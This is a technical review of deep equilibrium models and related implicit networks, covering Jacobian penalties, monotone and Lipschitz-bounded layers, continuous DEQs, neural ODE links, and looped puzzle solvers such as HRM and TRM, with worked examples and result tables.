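Bai and colleagues responded by adding a term to the loss that penalizes the Jacobian's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Whether repeatedly applying the layer converges near a fixed point depends on the Jacobian's largest absolute eigenvalue. Finding that eigenvalue at every training step would take too much computation, so they used the Frobenius norm, which is never smaller.

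The Jacobian J is too large to write down, but the Hutchinson estimator can estimate its squared Frobenius norm from a single product with it. The method draws a row vector ε of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, then computes the squared length of εJ. The jth entry of εJ is the sum over i of ε(i)·J(i, j). Squaring this entry gives cross terms that average to zero and factors ε(i)² that average to 1, so its average is the sum of the squares of column j. Adding these sums over all columns gives the squared Frobenius norm.

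For example, let J have rows (0.5, 0.3) and (0, 0.4), whose squared entries add up to 0.5, and use random signs for ε. With ε = (1, 1), the product is (0.5, 0.7) and its squared length is 0.74. With ε = (1, −1), it is (0.5, −0.1) and 0.26. The average is 0.5. Bai and colleagues draw ε from a normal distribution, and one draw per training example is enough because a batch averages over many examples. The full loss is

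ordinary loss + γ · |εJ|²/d

where d is the number of entries in the state and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The extra computation equals about one iteration of the backward solve, and training memory rises by about 30%.

| Task | Evaluations, without / with penalty | Result, without / with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 (perplexity, lower is better) | 30 / 12 | 24.0 / 24.9 |
| CIFAR-10, MDEQ | 17 / 6 | 93.6% / 93.1% |
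| ImageNet, small MDEQ | 27 / 14 | 75.4% / 74.5% |
| ImageNet, large MDEQ | 30 / 15 | 77.5% / 76.8% |

Stopping the unpenalized models early gave much worse results, with a perplexity of 29.2 after 12 evaluations on WikiText-103 and an accuracy of 89.1% after 6 on CIFAR-10. The penalty also cut the language model's training time from 3.1 to 1.5 times that of an 18-layer Transformer-XL, and it stabilized the transformer that had diverged when its normalization was moved.

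The penalty doesn't guarantee convergence. It is divided by d, so it measures an average over all directions in the state, and a few unstable directions barely affect it. If d is 110,000 and the Jacobian has one eigenvalue of 2 and is zero in every other direction, the penalty is only 4γ/110,000, yet repeatedly applying the layer diverges. Bai and colleagues found that the largest eigenvalue stayed low in their language model, but they say the method eases the growing instability and doesn't remove it.

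Image size also sets a lower limit on the number of iterations. If each output pixel depends on a 5 × 5 window, six applications of the layer spread information over a 25 × 25 window, a small part of an image 1,024 pixels wide. A strong penalty could still make the state settle within six iterations, but only by making the layer ignore distant parts of the image. Larger image size is probably why ImageNet needed more evaluations than CIFAR-10.

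### Weights that allow only one fixed point

A designer can also restrict the weights so that every setting training can reach has exactly one fixed point. Winston and Kolter (2020), in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, do this for layers of the form

z = σ(Wz + Ux + b)

where σ acts on each entry separately and never falls or rises with a slope above 1, as with ReLU and tanh.

Suppose that z and z′ are both fixed points for the same input, and let Δ be their difference. The values going into σ differ by WΔ, and the values coming out differ by Δ. In every entry, the outgoing difference has the same sign as the incoming one and is no larger. Multiplying the two differences entry by entry and adding up gives

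Δ · WΔ ≥ |Δ|²

The condition of Winston and Kolter is that, for some m > 0 and every vector v,

v · Wv ≤ (1 − m)|v|²

The two inequalities contradict each other unless Δ is zero, so there can't be two fixed points. In matrix notation the condition is I − W ⪰ mI.

To show that a fixed point exists, take the ReLU layer and move only part of the way at each step:

z ← ReLU((1 − α)z + α(Wz + Ux + b))

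The damped step has the same fixed points as the original layer. Let K be the largest factor by which I − W stretches a vector. Each step multiplies the squared distance between two states by at most 1 − 2αm + α²K², which is below 1 when 0 < α < 2m/K². The step is then a contraction, so it has a fixed point, and repeating the step converges to that point.

The condition is weaker than requiring the layer to be a contraction. In one dimension it requires only that W < 1. With W = −3 and Ux + b = 4, applying the layer repeatedly from 0 alternates between 4 and 0. The damped step with α = 0.25 reaches the fixed point, 1, in one step.

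To keep training inside the permitted set, Winston and Kolter build W from two unrestricted matrices, A and B:

W = (1 − m)I − AᵀA + B − Bᵀ

For any v, v · Wv equals (1 − m)|v|² − |Av|², because the contributions of B and Bᵀ cancel. Every choice of A and B therefore satisfies the condition, so gradient descent can change them freely. Every permitted W can also be written in this form.

The guarantee also limits how steep the model can be. Repeating the uniqueness argument with two different inputs, x and x′, shows that their fixed points differ by at most |U(x − x′)|/m. So no model of this kind with fixed weights can follow a function such as 1/x towards zero, though a DEQ with a less restricted layer can.

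On CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, a restricted model with 172,000 weights reached 74.0% accuracy. The other models with guaranteed outputs, a neural ODE and an augmented neural ODE, reached 55.3% and 58.9%. The small MDEQ, with 170,000 weights and no guarantee, reached 87.1%, but its lead overstates how much accuracy the restriction loses, because the MDEQ also has normalization and a richer layer. Winston and Kolter tried the fairer test of training the same layer without the restriction, but the models diverged within a few epochs, even with 300 iterations of Broyden's method. A larger restricted model, with a million weights and augmented training data, reached 89.0%.

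Broyden's method also diverged when the weights did satisfy the condition. It isn't guaranteed to find the fixed point even when there is only one, so Winston and Kolter used methods designed for such equations. They preferred Peaceman–Rachford splitting, which converges for any positive α but needs the inverse of I + α(I − W). For convolutions they computed it with Fourier transforms, which took two to three times as much computation as an ordinary convolution. The number of iterations still rose during training, because K grew.

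### Bounding the whole layer

The Lipschitz MDEQ, from Sato and Iiduka (2026), in *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models*, makes the whole multiscale layer a contraction. The Lipschitz constant of a chain of functions is at most the product of their constants, and that of a sum is at most the sum. Sato and Iiduka changed each part of the MDEQ so that the designer can set its constant:

- **Normalization.** Group normalization divides by the standard deviation of a group of features, which can be close to zero. With the usual safeguard of 10⁻⁵ under the square root, the bound is about 316. The new version only subtracts the mean, which brings the bound down to 1.
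- **Residual connections.** Adding g(x) to x gives a constant of up to 1 + c, where c is the constant of g. A weighted average, (1 − α)x + αg(x), gives (1 − α) + αc, which is below 1 whenever c is.
- **Convolutions and ReLU.** After every training step, the program shrinks any convolution that stretches vectors by more than a set factor. The slope of ReLU is also adjustable.
- **Fusion.** Copying a coarse grid onto a finer one can stretch distances by up to 8, so the fusion step gives less weight to distant resolutions.

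Multiplying the bounds for the residual block, the fusion step and the final layer gives a bound L for the whole layer. If L is below 1, both the forward and the backward solve must converge. Sato and Iiduka changed L by adjusting only the slope of ReLU, and compared the results on CIFAR-10 using models with 10 million weights:

| Model | Test accuracy | Forward evaluations in training | Training speed-up |
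|---|---|---|---|
| MDEQ | 93.23% | 17.9 | 1.00× |
| MDEQ with Jacobian penalty | 91.86% | 7.0 (fixed limit) | 2.22× |
| Lipschitz MDEQ, L = 14.43 | 93.73% | 16.0 | 1.28× |
| Lipschitz MDEQ, L = 1.0 | 91.44% | 5.4 | 3.33× |
| Lipschitz MDEQ, L = 0.03 | 90.47% | 2.0 | 4.75× |

Only the last row is strictly below 1. Sato and Iiduka call its loss of accuracy minor, but it amounts to about 40% more errors than the MDEQ makes. (The penalized model did worse here than the 93.1% that Bai and colleagues reported for it, so the comparison depends on the training setup.)

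At L = 0.03, the layer's output depends only weakly on its state. One application removes at least 97% of the distance to the fixed point, and two remove at least 99.9%. The fixed point can be at most about 3% more sensitive to the input than a single application of the layer. The model is in effect a shallow ordinary network, and its 90.47% accuracy suggests that CIFAR-10 needs little iteration.

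Comparing the remedies suggests that stronger guarantees leave a narrower class of functions. For layers of the form σ(Wz + Ux + b), every W that shortens all vectors by at least a fixed factor satisfies Winston and Kolter's condition, but so do many others, such as the scalar W = −3. The Jacobian penalty excludes no function and reduces accuracy the least in the experiments of Bai and colleagues. But the Lipschitz bound is loose, and some of the accuracy loss it causes may be unnecessary. Removing the limit on the convolutions voided the guarantee, yet the model needed fewer forward evaluations (3.8 instead of 5.4) and reached 91.94% accuracy instead of 91.44%.

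A DEQ may be easy to solve even without a guarantee that a solution can be found. *TorchDEQ* (2023), a software library, includes an 18-million-weight MDEQ that reached 75.7% accuracy on ImageNet and was solved by simply applying its layer repeatedly. It trained in 40% less time than an earlier accelerated version with the same accuracy.

### Learning to jump to the fixed point

*Consistency Deep Equilibrium Models* keeps the trained DEQ unchanged as a teacher and trains a second network, the student, to predict where the DEQ's solver will end up. The solver always starts from zero and uses Anderson acceleration, which combines the last few states with weights chosen to make the remaining gap small. The student learns to map any state the solver passes through to the last one.

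The student's prediction from a state z at stage t of the sequence is

c(t) · z + (1 − c(t)) · P(z, t, x)

where P is a network built like the DEQ's layer, with its own weights, and c(t) rises from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. Early on, the network supplies almost the whole answer, and near the end it makes only small corrections. One part of the loss compares each prediction with the teacher's final state. Another compares the predictions from neighbouring states, which keeps the student accurate when it takes several steps. A third uses the labels of the original task.

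| Evaluations | ImageNet accuracy, MDEQ / student | WikiText-103 perplexity, DEQ / student |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% / 47.1% | 255.9 / 47.9 |
| 2 | 9.7% / 58.3% | 223.4 / 39.0 |
| 8 | 71.3% / 74.0% | 104.3 / 26.4 |

The large gains at one and two evaluations are partly due to a weak comparison. The DEQs in the table are existing models that were stopped long before their solvers finished and were not retrained for so few steps. The Jacobian penalty provides a stronger baseline. With it, Bai and colleagues had reached a perplexity of 24.9 in 12 evaluations and 74.5% accuracy on ImageNet in 14. The student is also still slower than a layered network on text. It takes 0.37 seconds per batch to reach a perplexity of 26.4, while Transformer-XL takes 0.13 seconds to reach 24.3.

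The student needs a teacher whose solver already converges, so it doesn't make the original equation any easier to solve. It also doesn't solve an equation itself. Because c(t) approaches 1, the formula leaves almost any state unchanged near the end, so a state that has stopped changing there need not be a fixed point of the teacher's layer.

### A repeated block in an image generator

Researchers have also used implicit layers to generate images. The image generator VAR works from coarse to fine, predicting all the patches of one resolution at once from the coarser ones. In *Visual Implicit Autoregressive Modeling*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) kept VAR's first five and last five transformer blocks and replaced all the blocks between them with a single block applied repeatedly. The resulting model, VIAR, has 771 million weights, compared with 2.01 billion for the 30-block VAR.

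The comparison below uses images of ImageNet classes. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones, so lower is better.

| Model | FID | Peak memory | Pictures per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAR | 2.08 | 19.24 GB | 15.16 |
| VIAR, 10 repetitions at every resolution | 2.16 | 11.16 GB | 21.50 |
| VIAR, fewest repetitions tested | 2.43 | 8.53 GB | 32.08 |

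VIAR is faster at the default setting partly because it runs fewer blocks, 20 per resolution instead of 30. The same trained model can run at different speeds because the user can choose the number of repetitions for each resolution.

Jiang and colleagues describe the repeated block as a contraction, but its design doesn't bound its Lipschitz constant. Training instead encourages the state to settle by randomly varying the number of repetitions, as with the looped language model Huginn. The program repeats the block 0 to 10 times without recording gradients, then 1 to 12 more times with gradients. At the finest resolution, the cosine similarity between successive states (1 when they point in the same direction) reached 0.985 by the fifth repetition and about 0.999 by the tenth. A slowly drifting state could score as highly, so the better evidence is that 20 repetitions at every resolution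 gave the same FID as 10, 2.16, while 5 gave 2.27.

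## Running an ODE until it stops: a link between the two models

A DEQ repeats a layer and a neural ODE follows a vector field, but one equation connects them:

dz/dt = f(z; x) − z

Here f is the DEQ's layer and x is its input. The state stops moving when f(z; x) = z, so the resting points of this equation are exactly the layer's fixed points. An Euler step of length Δt gives

z + Δt · (f(z; x) − z) = (1 − Δt) · z + Δt · f(z; x)

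With Δt = 1, the Euler step gives f(z; x), a single application of the layer. A stack of tied layers with input injection is therefore Euler's method with steps of length 1. A shorter step gives a weighted average of the old state and the layer's output. Pineda's networks of the 1980s settled to a fixed point by following a differential equation of this form.

### A fixed point that the layers never reach

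The layer f(z; x) = −2z + x has one fixed point for every input, x/3. Repeating the layer doesn't find it, because each application multiplies the distance to x/3 by −2. The corresponding ODE is dz/dt = −3z + x. Along its paths the distance to x/3 shrinks as e^(−3t), whatever the starting point. An Euler step multiplies the distance by 1 − 3Δt, so Euler's method converges only if Δt is below 2/3. With x = 3, the fixed point is 1:

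| Step length | States after z = 0 |
|---|---|
| 1 (plain repetition) | 3, −3, 9, −15 |
| 2/3 | 2, 0, 2, 0 |
| 1/2 | 1.5, 0.75, 1.125, 0.9375 |
| 1/3 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

A network can therefore have a fixed point that stacking its layers does not reach. Here the fixed point exists and is unique, but each added layer moves the state farther from it.

The ODE can reach more fixed points than repeating the layer, but not all of them. Near a fixed point, repetition converges if every eigenvalue of the layer's Jacobian has an absolute value below 1, while the ODE only needs the real parts to be below 1. The layer f(z; x) = 2z + x meets neither condition because its eigenvalue is 2. Solutions of its ODE, dz/dt = z + x, move away from the fixed point at −x.

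*Robust Implicit Networks via Non-Euclidean Contractions* (Jafarpour, Davydov and colleagues, 2021) gives a general condition for the ODE to settle at a fixed point. The condition uses the one-sided Lipschitz constant of f, which is the greatest rate at which the equation dz/dt = f(z; x) can push two states apart. In one dimension, it is the largest slope of f, counted with its sign. For example, the layer −2z + x has an ordinary Lipschitz constant of 2 and a one-sided constant of −2. Subtracting z from f lowers the one-sided constant by 1, so if that constant is below 1 for f, the equation dz/dt = f(z; x) − z pulls all states together. Jafarpour and colleagues prove that f then has exactly one fixed point, and that Euler steps converge to it if they are short enough.

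Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020), in *Lipschitz-Bounded Equilibrium Networks*, used a closely related ODE to prove that layers of the form σ(Wz + Ux + b) have a unique fixed point under a weaker condition on W than Winston and Kolter's. For example, if W has the rows (0, p) and (0, q), Winston and Kolter's condition requires p² < 4(1 − q), while the weaker one requires only q < 1. The distance between any two paths of the ODE shrinks exponentially, so all paths approach the same resting point.

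### Integrating to infinity

*Continuous Deep Equilibrium Models* (Pal, Edelman and Rackauckas, 2022) turned the shared equation into a model, the continuous DEQ, which is a neural ODE with no end time. An adaptive solver follows dz/dt = f(z; x) − z until the state has almost stopped changing. One motivation was that applying a layer repeatedly can be slow even when it converges. A layer that multiplies the error by 0.9 leaves 35% of it after ten applications, whereas an ODE solver can take steps much longer than 1. A layer that multiplies the error by −0.9 overshoots each time, and a single step of about 0.53 would land on the fixed point.

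Training an ODE that runs until its state stops changing, with no set end time, took two to four times less computation than training a standard neural ODE. The saving is in the backward pass. The output of a standard neural ODE depends on the whole path, so the adjoint method has to integrate back along it. Once the state stops changing, it satisfies f(z; x) = z, so implicit differentiation gives the gradient by solving a single linear system.

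The adjoint method and implicit differentiation give the same gradient in the limit of long integration time. For dz/dt = f(z; x) − z with f(z; x) = −2z + x, the adjoint at a time s before the end is e^(−3s) times its final value. Integrating e^(−3s) over all s ≥ 0 gives 1/3, which equals the factor 1/(1 − J) in the implicit formula, since J = ∂f/∂z = −2. The early part of the path contributes almost nothing to the gradient.

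Pal and colleagues compared the models on CIFAR-10 with a network of 164,000 weights and one of 10.6 million. Their standard neural ODE used the same network with input injection, but its state did not have to reach a steady state. Each cell gives the result for the small network first and the large one second.

| Model | Test accuracy | Training time per batch | Backward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
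| Neural ODE | 83.5% / 89.0% | 1.61 s / 5.27 s | 1.24 s / 4.57 s |
| Continuous DEQ | 80.8% / 89.4% | 0.75 s / 1.28 s | 0.26 s / 0.74 s |
| Continuous DEQ with predicted start | 82.5% / 90.1% | 0.68 s / 0.66 s | 0.14 s / 0.13 s |
| Ordinary DEQ | 81.2% / 88.9% | 0.65 s / 0.63 s | 0.08 s / 0.11 s |

The ordinary DEQ, which Pal and colleagues solved with Broyden's method, trained at least as fast as either continuous version. The saving therefore comes from differentiating at a resting point, and continuous time adds nothing to it. Pal and colleagues recommend the continuous DEQ only where a continuous model is needed. They also note that it can replace a neural ODE only if the path doesn't matter, which rules out modelling a physical system over time.

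The third row of the table adds an explicit prediction of the fixed point, which the solver uses as its starting point. In one version, a separate network predicts the fixed point from the input, and an extra loss term pulls the prediction and the fixed point together. The version in the table needs no extra weights because it uses the layer's first output, f(0; x), as the prediction. On MNIST, it reduced the number of function evaluations from 18.3 to 4.0 and the training time from 5.2 to 1.3 minutes, with no loss of accuracy.

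A shorter path to the fixed point doesn't fully explain the saving. On the large CIFAR-10 network, most of the saving was in the backward pass, and prediction time did not fall (0.61 seconds without the extra term and 0.63 with it). Pal and colleagues suspect that the extra term makes the linear system easier to solve. That is plausible, since a layer whose first output is already close to its fixed point probably depends less on its state.

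### Homotopy continuation and HomoODE

The continuous DEQ approaches its fixed point without ever quite arriving. Homotopy continuation, a classical method for solving equations, leads to a different ODE, which arrives at a set time. It starts from an easy equation with a known solution, gradually changes it into the hard one, and follows the solution along the way. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Two Sides of The Same Coin*, apply it to z = f(z). Starting from z = 0, they mix the equations z = 0 and z − f(z) = 0:

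(1 − λ) · z + λ · (z − f(z)) = 0, which simplifies to z = λ · f(z)

At λ = 0 the solution is 0, and at λ = 1 it is a fixed point of f. Differentiating with respect to λ gives an ODE for the solution in between:

dz/dλ = (I − λJ)⁻¹ · f(z)

For f(z) = −2z + 3, the solution is z = 3λ/(1 + 2λ). It passes through 0.75 at λ = 0.5 and reaches the fixed point, 1, at λ = 1. The method can fail if the path is unbounded. For f(z) = 2z + 3, the path is 3λ/(1 − 2λ), which goes to infinity as λ approaches 0.5, so it never reaches the fixed point, −3.

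Ding and colleagues argue that a neural ODE also solves a fixed-point problem by this method, and that the two models differ only in that a DEQ includes the input in the equation while a neural ODE uses it as the starting point. They acknowledge as a limitation that they never write down the fixed-point problem that a given neural ODE solves. The claim also rules out very little, since any output is the fixed point of a layer that returns that output whatever its state.

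Their model, HomoODE, is in practice a neural ODE with input injection. It replaces the right-hand side of the equation above with a network F(z; x), which an ODE solver integrates from a fixed start time to a fixed end time. All inputs share one starting state, which Ding and colleagues train to lie at the average of the end states. This made predictions about 2.5 times faster than starting from zero.

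It also suggests why augmented neural ODEs work. Ding and colleagues treat the added coordinates, which start at zero, as the state z of a HomoODE. Because the flow is reversible, the full state at any moment still determines the input x, so x can influence how z changes, as it would with injection. They suggest that HomoODE does better because augmented models recover x inaccurately.

The table gives test accuracies. HomoODE had the fewest weights in every row, for example 132,000 on CIFAR-10 against about 170,000 for the others.

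| Data | HomoODE | DEQ | Neural ODE | Augmented neural ODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.6% | 99.5% | 96.4% | 98.2% |
| SVHN | 95.9% | 93.6% | 81.0% | 83.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.8% | 82.2% | 55.3% | 58.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.6% | 64.5% | 31.7% | 36.2% |

On CIFAR-10 the DEQ also took almost five times as long as HomoODE to make predictions. That DEQ is a weak one, though, since the small multiscale DEQ reached 87.1%, slightly better than HomoODE.

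HomoODE's lead over the neural ODEs may also have another cause. HomoODE passes each picture through ordinary convolutional layers before the ODE, while Dupont and colleagues' models, whose MNIST and SVHN scores match those in the table, fed pictures straight into the ODE. In *Dissecting Neural ODEs*, Massaroli, Poli and colleagues (2020) warn that such layers can make an ODE superfluous. In their example, two ordinary layers separated the disc from the ring before the data reached the ODE. They recommend testing the model without its ODE, but Ding and colleagues do not report such a test.

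### End times and starting points

The shared equation doesn't make the two models equivalent, because a neural ODE stops at a chosen time. For example, if dz/dt = −3z + 3 is solved from the starting points 0 and 10, the two states are about 0.5 apart after one unit of time and about 0.000003 apart after five. The gap never closes, so at any finite time the flow is invertible and the output still depends on the start. Both starts give exactly 1 only in the limit, where the map is no longer invertible.

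The end time of a neural ODE can depend on the input, and Massaroli and colleagues use a second network to choose it. Suppose a field moves every point on a line down at speed 1 until time 2, and up at speed 1 afterwards. The point that starts at 1 reaches −1 at time 2, while the point that starts at −1 falls to −3 and then rises to 1 at time 6. Stopping them at those times swaps the two points, which no flow on a line can do with a common end time. A DEQ with a unique fixed point has no comparable end time to choose, since running it longer only brings the state closer to the same answer.

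Dependence on the starting point probably also explains why predicting it helped Pal and colleagues but not Ding and colleagues. When Ding and colleagues predicted a separate start for each picture, HomoODE's speed and accuracy were disappointing. A better start reduces the work of solving a DEQ without changing the answer, but in a model with a fixed end time, changing the start also changes the output, so the vector field has to adapt whenever the predictor changes.

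The path to a DEQ's fixed point isn't unique either, because it depends on the solver, as Bai and colleagues noted in 2021. This matters for methods that need a single path for each input. *Consistency Deep Equilibrium Models* borrows its training method from generative models, where an ODE determines the path from each starting point. To get one path per input from a DEQ, it fixes both the starting state and the solver, then treats the solver's successive states as samples from a single ODE trajectory.

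### Why a DEQ needs input injection

A layer that has a unique fixed point and doesn't receive x gives the same output for every input, even if x sets the starting state. A DEQ with a unique fixed point therefore needs input injection.

A layer with several fixed points can retain slightly more information about the input. Repeating tanh(2z) takes every positive start to about 0.957 and every negative start to about −0.957, so the output preserves only the input's sign. Labovich (2026) proves in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* that this is typical. Without input injection, a smooth layer's fixed points are isolated from one another for almost every setting of the weights, so the input can only select among them. If normalization keeps the states bounded, there are only finitely many fixed points.

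The exceptions are fragile. The layer that sends (p, q) to (p, 0.5q + p), started from (x, 0), keeps x in its first entry and converges to (x, 2x). In effect, it stores the input in the state and injects it from there. But if the layer multiplies the first entry by 0.99 each time, the only fixed point is (0, 0), and after 500 repetitions the first entry is less than 1% of x.

Training such a network to choose the right fixed point is also hard. Near 0.957, each repetition of tanh(2z) shrinks the effect of the starting state about sixfold, so the gradient with respect to that state soon vanishes. Labovich trained small looped transformers to compute running totals along strings of 32 bits and tested them on strings of 512. Without injection, every configuration scored 0%.

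Injection can also help a state settle. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested 12-layer looped models with random weights. Every configuration was unstable without injection, while most had stable fixed points with it. Part of the reason is that a loop without injection carries its old state over at full strength, which puts it on the border of instability, whereas the usual starting weights of an injection layer tend to shrink the old state.

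The layer determines how much of the input survives. Huang and colleagues control this in looped language models by removing the part of the old state that points along the injected vector. The block then receives the input at the same strength on every repetition, including at a fixed point.

This applies less strongly to a short loop, whose result still depends on its starting state. *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Looping* (2026) compared several kinds of injection in models that run their loop four times. Injection changed average accuracy by between −0.55 and +0.45 points, about as much as accuracy varied between training runs of the same model without injection.

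A neural ODE is in the same position as a short loop. It stops at a finite time, and its flow is invertible, so the starting state is enough to carry the input. Injection is then optional, but it can still extend what the model can compute. Massaroli and colleagues give the example

dz/dt = −θ · (z + x), starting from z = x

At time 1 the state is −x + 2x·e^(−θ), which is within 1.4% of −x when θ = 5. The model therefore reverses the order of its inputs without extra dimensions, which a one-dimensional flow without input injection cannot do. Running this equation for one unit of time with a large θ is the same as running dz/dt = −x − z for a time θ. This second equation is the shared equation with f(z; x) = −x, and its resting point is −x.

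## Puzzle solvers that assume a fixed point

A DEQ's solver searches for a fixed point. Many other networks with tied weights repeat their layers a set number of times, and their designers assume that the state settles along the way. Puzzles are a good test of this assumption because hard ones need more steps than easy ones. If a network's state settles on the answer, running it for longer should let it solve larger mazes than those it was trained on.

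### Starting from another puzzle's answer

In *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (2022), Anil, Pokle and colleagues studied whether a network's answer depends on its starting state. They call a computation path independent if repeating the layer on a given input leads to the same long-run behaviour from every start, whether that is a fixed point or a cycle. For example, the layer (z + 1)/2 is path independent because every start leads to 1, but the layer z + 1 is not, because its state depends on the starting value and the number of times the layer is applied.

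Anil et al. (2022) expected path-independent networks to make better use of extra iterations. Gradient descent on a bowl-shaped function gets closer to the bottom the longer it runs, but running a weather simulation past Tuesday does not improve its forecast for Tuesday.

The asymptotic alignment score compares two runs on the same input. The first starts from the usual state, often all zeros. The second starts from the final state the network reached for a different input. The score is the cosine similarity between the two runs' final states, averaged over many inputs, with a maximum of 1.

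Two layers whose state is a single number show the extremes of the score for the inputs x = 1 and x = −1. For x = 1, the layer 0.5z + x reaches 2 whether it starts from zero or from −2, its fixed point for x = −1, so its score is 1. The layer tanh(2z + 0.1x) reaches 0.966 for x = 1 when it starts from zero, but −0.946 when it starts from −0.966, the value it reaches for x = −1. Its score is −1, and more repetitions would not raise it, because −0.946 is also a fixed point for x = 1.

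Anil and colleagues trained networks on 9 × 9 mazes and on 32-bit strings, for which the network must output after each bit whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. They then tested the networks on larger mazes and longer strings. Networks with high scores became more accurate as they ran for longer, while those with low scores got worse once they ran for more iterations than in training, even on puzzles like those in training.

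The score could miss a bad start that no other input produces, so the team also used an optimizer to search for the worst starting state. On 13 × 13 mazes, the network that scored 1.00 still solved every maze from the worst start the search found. A network that scored 0.32 fell from 87.1% accuracy to 0%.

To test for a causal link, they retrained 12 of the networks for bit strings. Starting half of each batch from random noise, or varying the number of iterations at random, raised both the scores and the accuracy. A penalty on alignment between runs lowered both. The experiment supports a causal link but doesn't isolate the effect of path independence, because these changes also affect other things. For example, a random number of iterations also trains the network to answer at many depths.

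Path independence does not require a fixed point. One network solved 99.98% of the mazes with plain repetition and 99.97% with Broyden's method, even though the two methods ended in different cycles. Evidently, the final layer's output does not have to depend on the part of the state that keeps changing.

### Two loops inside a third

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) relies on a fixed point more directly, because its training method assumes one. Wang, Li and colleagues at Sapient Intelligence, a Singapore company, introduced it in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025). It has 27 million weights and learns from about 1,000 examples per task. The tasks are Sudoku-Extreme, which consists of very hard Sudokus; Maze-Hard, which asks for the shortest path through a 30 × 30 maze; and ARC-AGI, which consists of grid puzzles where the solver must infer a rule from a few examples.

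The state of an ordinary recurrent network settles early, so later steps change almost nothing. Wang and colleagues tried to avoid this by using two modules, each a four-layer transformer. At every step, the fast module updates its state using its current state, the slow module's state and the input. After several steps, the slow module updates once using the fast module's latest state. This changes the fixed point that the fast module is approaching, so the fast module's state starts changing again.

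A version with one number per module shows the effect. Let the fast rule be l ← 0.5l + h + x and the slow rule h ← 0.5h + 0.1l, with x = 1 and both states starting at zero. While h is 0, the fast state converges toward 2. Two fast steps bring it to 1.5, and the slow step then raises h to 0.15, which moves the fast state's fixed point to 2.3. The two states together have a fixed point at l = 3.33 and h = 0.67.

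In the experiments, one forward pass makes six evaluations, in the order fast, fast, slow, fast, fast, slow. An outer loop repeats the pass up to 16 times, and each pass, or segment, starts from the final states of the previous one. After every segment, the network produces an answer from the slow state, and training computes a loss and updates the weights (deep supervision). Gradients do not flow between segments. During training, a learned signal determines when to stop working on a puzzle.

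HRM solved 55.0% of the Sudoku-Extreme test puzzles and 74.5% of the mazes, and scored 40.3% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1. An ordinary transformer of the same size, trained the same way, solved none of the Sudokus or mazes.

### What the one-step gradient leaves out

Even within a segment, HRM backpropagates only through the last fast evaluation and the last slow one. Wang and colleagues justify this with implicit differentiation, whose exact gradient contains the factor (I − J)⁻¹ = I + J + J² + …, where J is the Jacobian of the update at the fixed point. The one-step gradient keeps only I. If the state is a single number, the true factor is 2 when J = 0.5 and 10 when J = 0.9, but the one-step gradient uses 1 in both cases. As in the one-number DEQ of Dandapanthula and Ramdas, the one-step gradient has the right sign for any J below 1.

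When the state has more than one number, the one-step gradient can also have the wrong direction. For example, a layer might send (p, q) to (3q + a, b), where a and b are weights, with loss p − q. The layer reaches its fixed point, p = a + 3b and q = b, in two applications, and the loss there is a + 2b. The one-step gradient treats the q inside 3q as a constant, so it is the gradient of a − b plus a constant. A gradient descent step therefore lowers a and raises b by equal amounts, which increases the true loss.

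The shortcut therefore requires the state to have reached the fixed point and the layer to depend only weakly on the state there. These requirements are in tension with the design of HRM, because Wang and colleagues want the state to converge slowly so that many steps do useful work. When the state is a single number, slow convergence means that J is close to 1 or −1, and the missing terms are largest when J is near 1.

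### The Tiny Recursive Model

Jolicoeur-Martineau (*Less is More*, 2025) doubts that HRM has reached a fixed point when it applies the shortcut, because it has made only four evaluations by then. In the one-number version above, four evaluations bring the states to l = 1.9 and h = 0.15, far from the fixed point at l = 3.33 and h = 0.67. Later segments would get closer, but HRM averages fewer than two segments per puzzle when training on Sudoku-Extreme, and in the one-number version two segments bring h only to 0.46. Wang and colleagues offered a plot as evidence of convergence, but it came from a model with seven steps at each level, while their experiments used two. Jolicoeur-Martineau notes that even in that plot, the change in the slow state stayed well above zero at every step.

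The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) drops the fixed-point assumption of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). It replaces HRM's two modules with a single two-layer network and keeps two vectors, y for the current answer and z for intermediate work. One recursion updates z six times and then y once. Each segment runs three recursions, the first two without gradients, and backpropagates through all seven network evaluations of the third.

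Huang and colleagues point out that backpropagating through the last few steps gives the exact gradient of the loss with the earlier state held fixed, whether or not that state has converged. The same holds for HRM's two evaluations, so HRM's gradient is valid for a very short computation even if its justification failed. This may be why HRM learned so much.

TRM reached 87.4% on Sudoku-Extreme with 5 million weights, but 56.5% when trained with the one-step gradient, close to HRM's 55.0%. The gap is strong evidence that the missing terms matter. It doesn't show whether the state had reached a fixed point, because the one-step gradient can be poor even at an exact one. For example, if the state were one number with J = 0.9, the first seven terms of the series would sum to 5.2, while the full series sums to 10.

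Jolicoeur-Martineau also tried replacing the recursion with a fixed-point solver from the TorchDEQ library. Training was slower and the results were worse, so Jolicoeur-Martineau concluded that converging to a fixed point isn't essential. The paper gives no figures for this trial.

### The outer loop on ARC-AGI

ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, tested HRM on hidden tasks. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that the model scored 32% on the first version of the benchmark and 2% on the harder second version. Replacing the two modules with an ordinary transformer with the same number of weights lowered the score by only about 5 points, so the nested loops contributed little.

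The outer loop mattered much more. Allowing two segments instead of one raised accuracy by 13 points, and allowing eight doubled accuracy. Most of the benefit came from using more segments in training rather than at test time. When both ran only one segment at test time, a model trained with up to 16 segments scored more than 15 points higher than a model trained with one.

ARC Prize didn't measure whether the states converge, but the result makes it unlikely that HRM's ARC score depends on reaching an equilibrium at test time. Its Sudoku score may, since Wang and colleagues found that extra segments at test time brought minimal gains on ARC-AGI but clear gains on Sudoku, where a model trained with at most 8 segments improved when it ran for 16.

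ARC Prize also criticised HRM for identifying each puzzle by a learned code, which means it can't attempt a puzzle whose code it didn't see in training. Wang's team replied that giving the model example grids instead would be a complex engineering problem, and that in earlier tests the codes had worked significantly better when data were scarce.

### States that settle on wrong answers

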